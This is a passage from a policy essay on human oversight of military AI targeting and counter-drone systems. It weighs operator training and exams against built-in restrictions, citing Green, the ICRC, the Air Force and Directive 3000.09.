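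Hegseth signed a memo on drone defences in September 2026 that counts delivering a system as a success only if operators are trained and able to use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told officials to reuse other services' test results and to grant interim approvals while paperwork is unfinished. Operators may therefore start using a system before anyone has measured its errors in the places where they will use it.

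A good exam would also be hard to design. Suppose examiners want operators who catch 90% of the recogniser's wrong labels, so they test each candidate on 20 wrong labels and set the pass mark at 18. A candidate who catches 70% in the long run will pass only about 4% of the time, but one who catches 90% will still fail about a third of the time.

The exam must include correct labels as well as wrong ones, or someone could pass by rejecting everything. If the system gets one label in ten wrong in service and the exam matches that rate, the examiners need 200 pictures to include 20 wrong labels. For a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, they would need 20,000 pictures. In practice they would have to make errors more frequent in the exam, and candidates would then be more alert to them than they are at work.

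### The case for restricting the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise that a person will catch mistakes makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that is not good enough and lets its makers and buyers avoid responsibility when it fails.

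Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a decision and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review the proposal before the agency could go ahead.

Much of the evidence from experiments and accidents supports Green's doubts. If Hawley is right that people cannot stay alert for long while supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention, a better training course would not help.

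A restriction built into the system works whether or not the operator is paying attention. If the recogniser is built not to label night pictures, an operator who has never heard of its weakness will label them herself. Together they will get 94.4% right, the same as if she knew about the weakness and never forgot it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants restrictions of this kind in a treaty. Since 2021 it has urged governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would permit others only with limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use, in situations without civilians, and under effective human supervision. Under this proposal, governments would have to ban a weapon if nobody could predict when it would strike the wrong thing, even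 if its operators were well trained.

Some US Air Force officers favour restrictions for a more practical reason. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the service's command-and-control programmes, argued for narrow uses of AI in which operators still know roughly what the results should look like. They could then check the output using their knowledge of the task, without needing to know how the software fails.

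An Air Force experiment that the magazine describes shows how this could work. Software produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but some of its plans were unworkable. For example, it proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, which an officer who knows those weapons would recognise as a mistake. Speed is still a problem, because the software could produce 360 plans in an hour, while an officer who spends two minutes on each could check only 30.

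### The case for training

Supporters of training reply that somebody still has to decide when to use a system. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops will make this decision, and that they need to recognise when it may be inappropriate to delegate to a machine. A commander can often decide before an operation, with hours to think, so the evidence about bored or hurried supervisors doesn't apply to her in the same way. If she knows that the recogniser fails at night, she can forbid its use then.

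Built-in restrictions also work only for failures that designers foresaw and the system can detect. A recogniser can measure how dark a picture is, but a target database cannot withhold the record of a building that has become a school, because it does not contain that fact. An enemy may also create conditions that nobody tested. Probasco and colleagues therefore describe people as the last line of defence for keeping AI use within the law of war.

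A restriction can also do harm if people do worse without the system. If an operator alone identifies only 50% of night pictures correctly and the recogniser identifies 58%, accuracy would fall by eight percentage points when the recogniser refused to help. Against a missile that arrives too fast for anyone to act by hand, a refusal could leave people undefended. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by defining the goal as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which a system can meet and still fire.

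These replies support teaching commanders more than they support relying on an operator to catch errors at the last moment. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target does not choose when the army uses the software or how many targets it sends her. Probasco and colleagues recommend exams for operators like her, but they cite no trial in which operators who had passed such an exam caught more of a targeting system's errors.

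Directive 3000.09 could already require such a trial if the senior officials interpreted its word "demonstrated" as a count of the errors that ordinary crews catch in realistic exercises. They would then have the kind of evidence that Green asks for, and could refuse to approve a weapon whose crews caught too few errors. But under the 2023 text, the requirement would not apply to Patriot or Aegis if they are exempt from senior review, and it would probably not apply to Maven either.
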